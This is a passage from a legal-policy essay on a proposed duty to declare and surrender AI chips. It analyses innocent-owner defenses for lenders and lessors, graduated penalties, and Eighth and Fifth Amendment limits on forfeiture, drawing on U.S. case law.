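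An owner who knows the relevant facts is not an innocent owner, even if she misunderstands the law. In *United States v. Ferro*, Judge Carlos Bea (2012) considered a gun collection worth $2.55 million, which Robert Ferro had transferred to his wife, Maria, before a California court convicted him of possessing explosives. He told her, falsely, that he could still lawfully keep guns after the conviction became final. The trial court found that she did not know how many guns were in the house or where they all were. But she knew about the conviction and that he still had the guns, and the Ninth Circuit agreed that she was not an innocent owner.

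A chip lender could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it knows that the shell company has divided its 64 H100s into four lots of 16 and declared none of them, but the lender's lawyers wrongly advise that each lot falls outside the surrender duty. Under the reasoning in *Ferro*, the lender still knows of the conduct, so it has to rely on the second route.

The U.S. Code gives examples of what an owner can do under that route, such as promptly telling a law enforcement agency, and withdrawing permission to use the property or taking other reasonable steps in consultation with the agency. Owners don't have to do anything they reasonably believe would put people in physical danger. These examples suit a landlord whose tenant sells drugs better than a lender whose borrower has failed to file a declaration. The lender cannot file it for the company, and calling in the loan might only prompt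 the company to move the machines. A chip statute should provide that sending the agency the serial numbers and last known location is enough.

The law should also state that a lender's report protects only the lender. Paragraph 2 of the model clause accepts late declarations but does not specify who must send them. If a lender's report counted as a declaration, the borrower would keep its title because the lender had reported it.

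People who acquire an interest after the illegal conduct face a stricter test. They must have bought or sold for value in good faith and been "reasonably without cause to believe" that the property was forfeitable. Carelessness can therefore defeat a later buyer's claim but not an earlier lender's. Someone who received the chips as a gift would have no defense, because the only exception for people who gave nothing in return covers homes.

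It is hard to tell which test applies to undeclared chips. If a bank lends against them six months after the deadline, the failure to declare has already happened but is also still going on. The stricter test seems to fit better, because the chips became forfeitable before the bank had any interest in them and the bank could have searched the register. Congress could avoid the argument by treating the end of the 30-day grace period as the date of the conduct.

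### Owners and part-owners

The statute defines "owner" broadly, to include anyone with a lease, a lien, a mortgage or a recorded security interest in the specific property. It excludes general creditors, who are owed money but have no claim on any particular asset, and nominees who exercise no control over the property. It also excludes bailees, who hold property for somebody else, unless they identify the person they hold it for and show an apparently legitimate interest of their own.

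The nominee rule is the main protection against sham claims. In *Ferro*, the government argued that Maria was only a nominee for her husband, and the trial court assumed without deciding that she was an owner. The same issue could arise with chips if the shell company produced a "lender" run by the same people.

When an innocent owner has only a partial interest in the property, a court can divide the property, transfer it to the government with compensation for the owner, or let the owner keep it subject to a government lien. Suppose a lender is owed $1.2 million on 64 H100s worth $2 million. Dividing them would give the lender about 38 chips, which it would have to declare and surrender. Letting it keep all 64 would put it in charge of a covered cluster. Compensation makes more sense, but the U.S. Code postpones payment until the property "has been reduced to liquid assets". Chips that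 the government destroys are never sold, so a chip statute would need to provide for payment at an appraised value.

### Chips that are lawful once declared

All of this is irrelevant if section 983(d)(4) applies, because it bars anyone from claiming innocent ownership of "contraband or other property that it is illegal to possess". An H100 is an ordinary product, but the leading case also concerned an ordinary product, so the section could still apply.

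In *United States v. 144,774 Pounds of Blue King Crab* (2005), the government alleged that a Russian transport ship had switched off its monitoring equipment and taken on crab without reporting it, in breach of Russian law. Two companies, both called Deep Sea, had brought the frozen crab into Washington State and said they had not known of any violation. Their claim resembled a lender's. *Deep Sea Fisheries, Inc. v. United States*, written for the government by Clement, Johnson and colleagues, explains that it rested on a perfected security interest in the fishing boats' catch, meaning one that is enforceable against third parties.

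The companies argued that the exception covers only things that are inherently illegal to possess, which crab is not. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. According to the opinion on animallaw.info, Congress must have meant "other property" to add something to "contraband", so the phrase includes goods that become illegal to possess because of outside circumstances, such as cigarettes without the required tax stamps. The government still had to prove that the crab was illegal, but if it did, the companies' innocence would not matter.

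An undeclared chip is much like an unstamped cigarette, because an official procedure determines whether it is legal. Under *Blue King Crab*, a lender could not avoid the exception merely by showing that declared H100s are legal. The outcome would depend on what the chip statute prohibited.

A ban on possessing undeclared chips would almost certainly trigger the exception, and a ban on buying or receiving them probably would too. The Lacey Act, the wildlife statute in the crab case, bans importing, receiving or acquiring illegally taken fish. That list does not include possession, but the court held that crab acquired in violation of the Act was illegal to possess.

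A duty to declare is different because the owner's offense is a failure to file. The government could still argue that holding a chip without filing is a form of illegal possession. The lender's best reply is that the wrong is the company's failure to file, which a new holder could quickly correct. *Ferro* gives this some support. Robert, a convicted felon, could not legally possess any of the guns, but the court still considered Maria's innocence for the collectable ones, which other people could own. She had conceded the machine guns and silencers. The support is limited because she lost anyway and the court did not need to decide how far the exception went.

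The lender would probably win this argument under a pure declaration duty, but no lender would want to finance billions of dollars of hardware without being sure of winning. Paragraph 6 of the model clause removes the doubt by excluding undeclared chips from the exception.

That paragraph covers only forfeiture for non-declaration. Clement and colleagues also defended a broader theory that "contraband" includes ordinary goods that somebody has imported or exported illegally. The trial judge had accepted this theory, but the Ninth Circuit left the question open. If another court adopted it, a lender whose borrower tried to smuggle H100s to China could lose CAFRA's defense even in a money-laundering case, where the defense is normally available.

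The trial court let a third party buy the crab before the case ended, and Clement and colleagues explained that judicial action had ended its status as contraband. A court could do the same for chips by approving a sale to a monitored facility, with the proceeds held for whoever wins the case.

### When the government sues under customs law

*United States v. Davis* shows how much CAFRA's exclusion of customs forfeitures can matter to somebody who has done nothing wrong.

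In 1985 a company partly controlled by Sharyl Davis paid a Texas gallery a fair price of $8,500 for the Camille Pissarro print *Le Marché*. A thief had stolen the print from a French museum four years earlier. Davis later took ownership of it and displayed it at home for more than ten years. The theft came to light only after she sent the print to Sotheby's for auction.

The government sued for the print in 2006 under section 981 of Title 18 and section 1595a of Title 19. The trial judge found that Davis was an innocent owner and ruled for her on the section 981 claims. She lost the print under section 1595a, because customs law put the burden of proof on her. A jury found that she had failed to prove either that the print was not the stolen one or that the thief had not knowingly dealt in it across a border.

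In *United States v. Davis* (2011), Judge Lynch, writing for the Second Circuit, upheld the forfeiture. Section 1595a contains no innocent-owner defense, and the court declined to borrow CAFRA's. The government did not owe Davis compensation under the Takings Clause because it had acquired the print through a lawful forfeiture. She also could not recover attorneys' fees for the claims she had won, because she had gone to court to keep the print and failed. The Second Circuit has since applied the ruling to two other artworks.

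The exclusion was partly tactical. Lynch cited an account by David Smith, a lawyer involved in the reform, that its backers left out Title 19 to stop the House Ways and Means Committee, which handles customs bills, from blocking the reform. Davis argued that the courts should therefore give effect to what the reformers had really wanted. Lynch replied that the compromise was the law Congress had passed.

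Like Davis, a chip lender would have no innocent-owner defense in a suit under section 1595a(d), or under a surrender duty that Congress put in Title 19 without adding one. Nothing in the history suggests that Congress decided innocent lenders deserve less protection in customs cases, so the history would be a poor reason to deny them the defense again.

### Five claims to the 64 chips

Now assume that the government sues under the model clause. CAFRA applies, and the exception for contraband does not.

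Lending against AI chips is an established business. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, announced a $2.3 billion debt facility in August 2023, backed by its Nvidia chips, and another of $7.5 billion in May 2024. It borrowed through subsidiaries set up to hold the hardware and the related customer contracts. Owning chips and little else therefore does not by itself make a company suspicious, and a lender could deal with such a company in good faith.

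The lender in the example recorded its security interest before the surrender duty began, so it only has to prove that it did not know about the failure to declare. It should win and receive the $1.2 million it is owed, if the chips are still worth that much. If they sold for $980,000 after two years in court, the lender would have to bear the shortfall or pursue the company for it. A lender that had never recorded its interest would have a weaker claim, because the government would argue that it was only a general creditor.

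Suppose instead that the company leased the chips from a lessor. This is also realistic. In October 2025 the press reported that Elon Musk's company xAI planned to rent Nvidia chips for five years from a separate company that would raise the money to buy them.

CAFRA reverses the result in *Calero-Toledo*, so a lessor that did not know of the breach keeps its title, and the government can forfeit only the shell company's right to use the chips. The lessor gets the chips back but must then declare them and deliver them to a monitored facility. But if the statute required the owner as well as the company in possession to declare the chips, the lessor would have committed the breach itself.

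Commercial law treats some leases as loans. If the company could buy the chips for a dollar at the end of the term, the lessor would normally be treated as a secured lender. The lessor would then need to have recorded its interest, and its claim would be for money.

The data center operator has no claim to the chips and is at most a bailee. If its hosting bill is unpaid, it is a general creditor, unless its contract or state law gives it a lien on the equipment.

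The operator can claim the switch that mainly serves the company's machines. It would have to prove that it did not know about the undeclared chips, and it probably could. Eight servers with eight H100s each can draw about 80 kilowatts, so the operator must have known that a customer was running powerful hardware, but it could have known this without knowing that the hardware was missing from the register. If the agency had already warned the operator, the operator would need to show that it had cooperated, for example by preserving records and disconnecting the customer when asked.

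**A cloud customer.** A biotechnology firm has paid the shell company in advance for six months of computing time, which it uses remotely. It loses the time and the money, because it bought a service and has no property interest in particular chips. Its only claim is against the shell company.

The firm might do better if its contract gave it exclusive use of eight identified servers. It could then argue that it had a lease, which CAFRA recognizes. But that argument is risky, because a firm that controlled the machines might count as their holder and so have had a duty to declare them. The firm has a stronger case for getting its data back. The government has no need for the firm's research, so a chip statute should let innocent customers copy their files under supervision before the servers are stored or destroyed.

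**A later buyer.** Three months after the deadline, another company buys all 64 chips at the market price. If it declares them at once, it hardly needs the innocent-owner defense, because a late declaration prevents forfeiture under paragraph 2. If it knows about the surrender duty and declares nothing, it has itself breached the duty and should lose.

The defense matters more for someone who buys only eight of the chips. Eight H100s are below the threshold, so this buyer may have no duty to declare anything. But the chips were already forfeitable when the seller held them, and under the reasoning in *Henderson's Distilled Spirits* the government could still claim them after the sale. The buyer would have to show that they paid a fair price and had no reason for suspicion. Missing labels or a seller who could not produce a register entry would probably defeat the defense. Even without warning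 signs, a professional dealer would struggle to explain why it had not checked.

### Which rule Congress should choose

CAFRA's defense is one of several rules Congress could apply to undeclared chips. The table compares four of them, assuming that no claimant knew about the breach.

| Claimant | Full CAFRA defense | Defense only after a register check | Payment for lenders only | Remission only |
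|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | Paid, up to the chips' value | Paid if it checked | Paid, up to the chips' value | Agency decides |
| Lessor | Gets the chips back, subject to the surrender duty | The same, if it checked | Nothing | Agency decides |
| Data center operator (switch) | Keeps it | Keeps it, if the check applies only to chips | Nothing | Agency decides |
| Cloud customer | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing, as a general creditor |
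| Buyer of eight chips | Keeps them if it had no cause for suspicion | Keeps them if it checked | Nothing | Agency decides |

One argument for the full defense is Stevens's in *Bennis*, that people should not be punished for something they had no part in and no reason to suspect. The defense also lets honest companies borrow against their chips at reasonable rates. But it rewards lenders for not asking questions, and it invites insider loans. If the people behind the shell company lent it $1.8 million through another company they secretly owned, a successful claim would return 90 percent of the chips' value to them. Prosecutors could defeat the claim by proving the connection, though they might not find it.

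Even a loan made in good faith reduces the owner's loss. When the government pays the lender $1.2 million, it also pays off the shell company's debt, so the company loses only the $800,000 it had invested. Congress could fix this by letting the government take over the lender's claim against the company and anyone who guaranteed the loan.

Requiring lenders, lessors and buyers to check the register would deal with willful ignorance. The lender already has a list of serial numbers, or can demand one, and checking it against the register should cost very little relative to a $2 million loan. The agency could confirm whether a given number was on the register without publishing the location of every chip. The requirement would change little for later buyers, who are already expected under CAFRA to notice warning signs. It would be a new obligation for existing lenders and lessors, so Congress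 would have to give them time to comply.

The requirement could be unfair to small lenders that miss it, and to careful lenders whose borrowers give them serial numbers copied from someone else's declared chips. A lender that honestly searched for the numbers it was given should keep its protection. A check at the time of the loan would not show whether the borrower later moves its chips or stops updating its entries, but it would create a dated record, which would make a false claim of ignorance easier to disprove.

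Paying only lenders would keep credit available without returning any hardware to private hands. This is hard to justify to lessors, however, because a lease and a secured loan can finance the same chips on almost the same terms. Lessors would simply redraft their leases as loans. The rule would also make insider loans the obvious way to protect an investment in hidden chips, and it would leave the buyer of eight processors without compensation.

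Remission gives officials the most freedom. In customs cases, 19 U.S.C. 1618 lets them return property or reduce the loss if they find no willful negligence or no intention to break the law, or if there are mitigating circumstances. The Department of Justice's *Consolidation of Seizure and Forfeiture Regulations* added CAFRA's innocent-owner test to the department's remission rules (28 C.F.R. Part 9). Officials can therefore help a claimant such as Davis, who has no defense in court. They can also refuse a suspicious lender without proving at trial who controls it, which makes remission the hardest of the four rules to exploit.

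A claimant who seeks remission is asking for a favor. An agency that may keep the chips or the proceeds decides whether to give them up, and courts rarely review its reasons. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined the majority in *Bennis* partly because Michigan's courts could prevent unfair results. Remission leaves that task mostly to the agency that seized the property. A bank deciding whether to lend $2 billion could not rely much on the chance that an official would grant remission.

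The register check is the best of these rules for people with an interest in the chips themselves. It asks for something that an honest lender can do cheaply, and a lender that finds chips missing has a financial reason to report them. The ordinary CAFRA defense is enough for switches and other equipment, whose owners may have no list of serial numbers to check. Remission should remain available for claimants who narrowly fail, such as a small lender that searched a week late. Congress could add the following to the model clause:

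7. A person with an interest in an AI chip is an innocent owner only if they also searched the register for it, within 90 days after the deadline or, if they acquired the interest later, before acquiring it. They must promptly report any chip they find to be missing. A report protects only the person who makes it. The government shall pay an innocent lender what it is owed, up to the chip's appraised value at seizure, and may recover that sum from the borrower and any guarantor.

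## Graduated penalties and their constitutional limits

Paragraph 7 deals with people who had no part in the breach. Owners who did break the surrender duty will vary widely in culpability. A firm that files three weeks late and a company that removes serial numbers have both failed to declare their chips, but only the second has tried to defeat the register. Congress could give officials graduated penalties, from a notice to comply up to prosecution, and specify what justifies each one.

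### Why a bigger breach should cost more

The economist George Stigler explained in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) why a legislature should not attach its heaviest penalty to every offense. If a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, he argued, the thief might as well steal five thousand. Under this principle, which economists call marginal deterrence, penalties must rise with the seriousness of the offense to discourage offenders from doing something worse.

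Suppose a company has declared 60 H100s and finds four more in a storeroom after the deadline. If a single undeclared chip could lead to the forfeiture of all the company's hardware and 20 years in prison for its directors, reporting the four would be dangerous. Under the same rule, an owner who has not yet filed and is tempted to leave out four of 64 chips would face no heavier penalty for leaving out all of them.

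Forfeiture under paragraph 1 of the model clause mostly keeps the penalty in proportion to the offense, because it takes only the undeclared chips. An owner would risk losing about $125,000 for hiding four chips and $2 million for hiding 64. Fixed fines and prison terms don't adjust this way, so Congress would have to write a scale for them.

Stigler's point is weaker if hiding more chips makes discovery much more likely, since the larger breach would then carry a larger expected penalty even if the penalty itself were flat. That may be true of a hall with thousands of processors, but 64 hidden chips are probably not much more likely to be discovered than four, because Scher and colleagues expect satellites and electricity records to miss clusters that small.

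### Fines and settlements under ECRA

ECRA already separates ordinary violations from willful ones. For each violation, the U.S. Code allows a civil fine of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Commerce Department can also revoke violators' export licenses or ban them from exporting. A willful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

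Inflation adjustments have raised the fixed $300,000 amount to $374,474 (eCFR, *§ 6.3 Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*). That figure dates from 2025, and the White House budget office canceled the 2026 adjustment for all federal civil penalties (Baker McKenzie, *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*, 2026). At about $31,250 per H100, the fixed amount is the maximum penalty for shipments of up to five chips. For six or more, the maximum is twice the shipment's value.

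The department's penalty guidelines divide the civil range further. Officials first decide whether a case is egregious, mainly by looking at willfulness or recklessness, management's awareness and the harm to the aims of export control. They then ask whether the exporter reported the violation itself. Under the version that the department adopted in September 2024, the starting points for an unlawful export of 64 H100s, worth $2 million, would be:

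| | The exporter disclosed it | The department found out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to $1 million | Up to $2 million |
| Egregious | Up to $2 million | Up to $4 million |

Officials adjust these amounts for other factors. A deliberate decision not to report a significant violation counts against the exporter. An effective compliance program should ordinarily count in its favor, as the U.S. Code also requires. A surrender program most needs to copy the discount for disclosure, because it gives a company that has already broken the law a reason to come forward.

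Recent settlements cover most of the penalty range. In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments worth about $126 million to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The penalty was twice the shipments' value, the most ECRA allows. Cadence Design Systems, which supplies chip-design software, settled in July 2025 over about $45 million of sales to a Chinese military university. It agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay more than $140 million in total, including a Commerce Department civil penalty of about $95 million before credits. Some of its employees in China had hidden the university's identity from colleagues, which helps explain why prosecutors took part.

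In a smaller case, a California manufacturer settled 18 violations in April 2026 involving about $400,088 worth of brushes, which it had sold through distributors to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) reports a penalty of $1.7 million, all of it suspended. At the current rate, 18 violations could have cost at least $6.7 million. A suspended penalty normally becomes payable if the company breaks the settlement terms, so it can keep pressure on a careless firm without taking its money immediately.

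A chip statute that adapts ECRA's formula should base the fine on the appraised value of the chips instead of the value of the transaction, because a company that keeps running undeclared chips has made no transaction.

### The "corporate death penalty"

Sanders and Casar's proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is harsher. Companies that violate or try to circumvent its prohibitions would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* compares these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The sponsors' summary includes no lesser penalty for companies.

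The bill would regulate AI systems and their developers, whereas a surrender duty would apply to hardware. Besides banning superintelligence, the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations until a new federal department had set rules. After that, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 64 H100s would need about five years for a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the owner of a small hidden cluster might never come close to the bill's threshold.

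The prohibition on dangerous systems is much wider. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. One is the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors say current models have. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. If a chip statute's criminal penalties covered recklessness too, a firm that ignored its mail could face the same level of penalty as one that forged its records.

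The bill allows some variation in penalties. Twenty years is the maximum sentence, so judges could impose much less, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the maximum would apply only in some cases. He also considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

Neither seizure nor forfeiture appears in the sponsors' summary. The nearest power is the new department's authority to supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence, which could mean deleting software and leaving the hardware alone. A bill that relied on dissolving companies would also need a forfeiture clause, because dissolution does not by itself transfer a company's property to the government. Creditors are normally paid first, and shareholders take what is left. If a court dissolved the shell company, the people behind it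 could therefore end up owning the 64 chips directly, and they could set up another company the next day.

### Five steps for undeclared chips

The following steps for graduated penalties would fit the model clause. Paragraph 1 would let officials seize chips as soon as the 30-day grace period ended, so the third step also limits when they should use that power.

| Step | What moves a case to it | Who decides | Consequence |
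|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to comply | A sales record or inspection suggests that a chip is missing from the register | Agency | The owner has 14 days to declare the chip or explain |
| Daily civil penalty | The grace period has ended and the chip is still undeclared | Agency, with a right to go to court | 0.1 percent of the chip's value for each day until declaration or seizure |
| Seizure and forfeiture | The owner ignores a second notice, or the chips are likely to disappear | Court | Loss of the undeclared chips |
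| Loss of licenses | A false declaration, a second breach within five years, or moving chips after a notice | Agency, after a hearing | A ban on buying, exporting or hosting AI chips |
| Prosecution | Evidence that somebody knew of the duty and hid chips to avoid it | Prosecutor and jury | Fines and prison |

The daily rate only illustrates a penalty that grows with both the number of chips and the delay. The right rate depends on how likely officials are to find the chips. In this example, the penalty is $31.25 a day for one H100 and $2,000 a day for 64.

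Existing and proposed daily penalties often fail on one of these points. An exporter who files shipment information late owes up to $1,740 a day, capped at $17,412 per violation. After ten days at that rate, further delay adds almost nothing to the penalty. A 2025 AI safety bill, summarized in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, would charge at least $1 million a day. Two days of penalties would equal the value of all 64 H100s, and the minimum would be the same for a company with a thousand times as many.

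The statute that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to what a surrender duty needs. Its current maximum is $9,624 for a record-keeping violation and $48,119 for obstructing an inspection, and each day of obstruction counts as a separate violation. Congress evidently considered obstruction several times worse than poor record-keeping. A chip statute could likewise set a higher daily penalty for an owner who refuses entry to inspectors.

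Revoking a license has little effect on a company that has none. ECRA partly solves this problem by letting the Commerce Department bar a convicted offender from exporting for up to ten years and extend the bar to anyone connected to the offender through ownership, control or a position of responsibility. A chip statute should adopt the same rule for its fourth step. Otherwise the people behind a shell company could buy more processors through another one.

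Congress could also grade the prison terms. Five years might be enough for hiding chips, with 20 years reserved for people who also used them in a prohibited training run. Someone who had already hidden a cluster would still have a strong reason not to start the run.

### When officials should skip a step

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, makes the best-known case for such a ladder. It argues that regulators should begin with persuasion and escalate only if a firm does not cooperate. Many firms will comply when somebody explains the rule, and treating them as criminals from the start wastes money and makes them resentful. But persuasion works partly because firms know the regulator can punish them. Ayres and Braithwaite also warned that a regulator with only one drastic sanction rarely dares to use it, so firms stop taking the threat seriously. A statute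 that imposed the corporate death penalty even for a late form would have this weakness.

The example pyramid in Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* starts with persuasion and escalates through warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties and license suspension to license revocation. That order suits a nursing home or a mine, which cannot operate without its license. For hidden chips, criminal penalties belong at the top, because the people behind a shell company may have no license to lose and have most reason to fear prison.

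The theory also assumes that the regulator and the firm deal with each other repeatedly. Officials can learn whether a known data center company is careless or dishonest from how it answers a letter, but they cannot do this with a company whose only address is an empty office. A letter might even alert the owner to move the machines before officers arrive.

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black raised a related objection in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), arguing that a regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels when a risk is potentially catastrophic. The 64 H100s would need only about six months to complete a prohibited training run, so a long exchange of letters could use up much of the time available to stop it.

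These objections are convincing for hidden clusters, but they don't justify starting every case with a seizure. Officials should send a notice first if they know who owns the chips and see no sign of concealment. If labels are missing, the customer's name is false or the chips are about to move, officials should seek a warrant at once and work out the other penalties later.

Graduated penalties can also encourage owners to wait for the first letter before complying. The daily penalty reduces that temptation because it starts when the grace period ends, whether or not a letter has arrived. Agencies should still be able to waive the daily penalty for an owner who could not realistically have known about the duty.

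### Three owners with 64 chips

Suppose three companies each own 64 H100s.

The first rents out computing time and declares all its chips 20 days after the grace period ends, before anyone has contacted it. At the full rate it would owe $40,000. If the statute halves the penalty for voluntary disclosure, as the Commerce Department's guidelines halve the starting penalty in an export case, it owes $20,000 and keeps title to the chips.

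The second company has bought a start-up and declares only the 48 chips it already had. The agency sends two letters about the start-up's 16 chips to an office the company has closed, although the company's own address is in the register. Officers find the 16 chips 90 days after the grace period. Forfeiture looks harsh here. If the agency could easily have used the right address, it should send another notice. If the letters reached the company and nobody opened them, the case for taking the 16 chips is much stronger.

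The third is the shell company. It declares nothing and removes the labels, and officers find the machines after a year.

| | Late filer | Careless firm, if the letters arrived | Deliberate hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily penalties | $20,000 | $45,000 | $730,000 |
| Chips forfeited | None | 16, worth $500,000 | 64, worth $2 million |
| Licenses | Unaffected | Unaffected after a first breach | Ban on the company and the people who control it |
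| Prosecution | No | No | Yes, if investigators can identify the people responsible |
| Financial loss before any criminal fine | $20,000 | $545,000 | $2.73 million |

The careless firm has a good reason to search its own storerooms. If it had found the 16 chips and declared them on day 60, it would have owed $15,000 and lost no hardware.

But the discount for disclosure could help owners who hide their chips. The shell company could run its chips for a year, hear that an inspection was coming, and then declare them and pay only $365,000. Congress should end the discount after perhaps 90 days. Even the full $730,000 might be worth paying if the chips had earned more than that in the meantime, so the statute could let courts add the owner's profits to the penalty.

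The figures for the hider are also partly theoretical, because once the government has taken the shell company's chips, it may never collect the daily penalties and may have to pay the lender as well. Penalties on the people who control the company matter most in this case, and they depend on finding those people.

### How much the government can take

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. In *Austin v. United States* (1993), the government sued to take the mobile home and body shop of a South Dakota man who had sold two grams of cocaine. The Supreme Court held that civil forfeiture counts as a fine if it serves at least partly as punishment. It reasoned in part that Congress had protected innocent owners, which suggested that forfeiture depended on blame. The model clause also protects innocent owners, so a court would probably treat the forfeiture of undeclared chips as a fine.

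The Court chose a test five years later, in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), and the facts of that case make forfeiture under a surrender duty harder to defend. Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave for Cyprus with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was lawful, he owed it to a creditor, and he could have taken all of it out of the country if he had filled in a form. The Court held, 5–4, that a forfeiture is unconstitutional if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offense, and that taking all the cash would fail that test. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the government had lost only information. He also noted that under the sentencing guidelines Bajakajian faced at most six months in prison and a $5,000 fine, which was about 1.4% of the cash.

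An owner of undeclared chips would argue that they, too, had only failed to report lawful property. The government's best answer is that the information matters far more here. Cash leaving the country in a suitcase is mostly harmless, whereas a surrender duty exists to locate computing capacity and bring it under supervision. That answer is persuasive for a cluster that could complete a prohibited training run, but much weaker for a university laboratory that thought it had 16 H100-equivalents and had 20.

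Courts often compare the value of the property with the maximum fine for the offense. In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), Indiana tried to take a $42,000 Land Rover from a man who had sold a small amount of heroin, an offense with a maximum fine of $10,000. The Supreme Court decided only that the Excessive Fines Clause binds the states, and Indiana's courts later ruled that he should keep the car. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, presumes that a forfeiture is constitutional if the property is worth no more than the maximum fine Congress has set.

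If Congress copied ECRA, the maximum civil fine for 64 undeclared H100s would be $4 million, twice what the chips are worth. The Eleventh Circuit would then presume that forfeiting the chips is constitutional. But Congress cannot guarantee that result by setting a high maximum fine. Bajakajian's offense carried a maximum of $250,000 and five years in prison, and Justice Thomas gave more weight to the much lower sentencing range for someone like him.

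A graduated system therefore gives careless owners an argument against forfeiture. The laboratory's 20 H100s are worth $625,000, and 60 days of penalties at the illustrative rate would cost it $37,500. Its lawyers could point out that losing the chips would cost nearly 17 times as much as the penalty officials normally charge for the same delay. The argument would be weaker if the laboratory had ignored two notices, because the breach would be more serious. The second notice also helps the government, since it creates evidence of how serious the breach was.

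CAFRA provides a procedure for applying the constitutional test. Under section 983(g), a claimant can ask the court to compare the forfeiture with the gravity of the offense. The claimant must prove gross disproportion by a preponderance of the evidence, at a hearing without a jury. If the claimant succeeds, the court must reduce or eliminate the forfeiture. In the laboratory's case, it could order the return of all 20 chips, though they would still be subject to the surrender duty. An owner who never comes forward cannot use section 983(g), so the shell company would have to give up its anonymity to raise this defense.

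The Supreme Court held in *Bennis* that a valid forfeiture requires no compensation, and the same rule applied to Davis's print. If the government took title to chips from owners who had obeyed the law, it would probably have to pay, because the Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that the Takings Clause protects personal property as well as land.

### Penalizing the same breach twice

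The shell company's owners might lose their chips in a civil case and then face a criminal trial over the same concealment. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from punishing someone twice for the same offense, but this protection seldom applies to civil forfeiture.

Michigan police found marijuana growing next to Guy Ursery's house. The government sued for the house, Ursery paid $13,250 to settle, and prosecutors then convicted him of growing the drug. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Ursery* (1996). It asked whether Congress had intended the forfeiture to be civil and, if so, whether the forfeiture was so punitive in practice that a court should ignore the civil label. The Congressional Research Service describes forfeitures for which a court should ignore the label as "so utterly punitive as to belie remedial classification".

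A forfeiture can therefore be a fine under *Austin* without counting as punishment for double jeopardy. The Excessive Fines Clause limits how much the government can take, and it applies even when a forfeiture is only partly punitive. Double jeopardy would block the second case completely, and the Court requires much clearer proof that the forfeiture is punitive before it will do that.

The government can also seek forfeiture after a criminal trial. In *United States v. One Assortment of 89 Firearms* (1984), a jury had acquitted a man of dealing in guns without a license, and the government then sued for the guns. The Supreme Court allowed the suit because an acquittal shows only that prosecutors did not prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. By the same reasoning, if a jury acquitted the shell company's director because it was unsure what he knew, the government could still forfeit the chips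 by showing that they were not in the register.

The other steps are probably safe as well. *Hudson v. United States* (1997) allowed prosecutors to charge three Oklahoma bankers over the same transactions for which federal regulators had already fined them and barred them from banking. A daily penalty and a ban on buying chips closely resemble those sanctions. A minimum of $1 million a day for a small cluster would be harder to describe as civil, although a defendant would still need very clear proof that it was criminal.

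Congress should let judges take earlier penalties into account at sentencing. The Constitution may allow the government to collect a daily penalty, the chips and a criminal fine for one breach, but the combined amount could fail the test in *Bajakajian* even if each part would pass alone.

### Declarations that incriminate the owner

The Fifth Amendment also protects people from having to incriminate themselves, which limited enforcement of the first federal gun register. Miles Haynes faced charges for possessing an unregistered short-barreled shotgun. At that time, people who had obtained such weapons lawfully generally did not have to register them separately, so the duty fell mainly on those who had broken another part of the law. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the privilege against self-incrimination was a complete defense, because registering would have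 amounted to a confession. Congress rewrote the law that year, and the Court upheld the new version in *United States v. Freed* (1971).

An ordinary chip declaration is much less vulnerable to a self-incrimination challenge than the register in *Haynes*. Owning H100s is lawful, most owners are businesses, and a company that declares on time admits no wrongdoing. The problem arises for an individual who files late, stole the chips, or used them for a prohibited training run.

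Paragraph 2 of the model clause forbids prosecutors to use a declaration as evidence of an earlier offense, but this is probably too narrow. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government can compel testimony if it grants immunity covering both the testimony and any evidence derived from it. Under paragraph 2, investigators could read a late declaration, visit the address it lists and use what they found there as evidence. Congress should extend the paragraph to cover "anything derived from" the declaration.

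Under that change, prosecutors who were already investigating an owner would have to prove that their evidence did not come from the declaration, and an owner might file a long declaration in the hope of tainting the case. Agencies could reduce this risk by dating and sealing their investigation files before they open a late declaration.

ECRA offers a narrower model. Under section 4820(g), nobody can refuse the Commerce Department's enforcement demands on the ground of self-incrimination, but an individual who specifically claims the privilege receives immunity for the information and any evidence derived from it. The government then knows who has immunity and can plan its case accordingly. This would work less well for a surrender program than automatic protection, because someone deciding whether to declare hidden chips is unlikely to start by telling the government that the answer might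 be incriminating.

The privilege against compelled self-incrimination does not prevent the agency from basing a daily penalty on a late declaration. In *United States v. Ward* (1980), an Oklahoma oil operator had to report a spill and then received a $500 penalty for it. The Supreme Court held that the penalty was civil, so the privilege did not apply. A court might rule differently if the penalty were very large, which is another reason to keep penalties at the lower steps modest.

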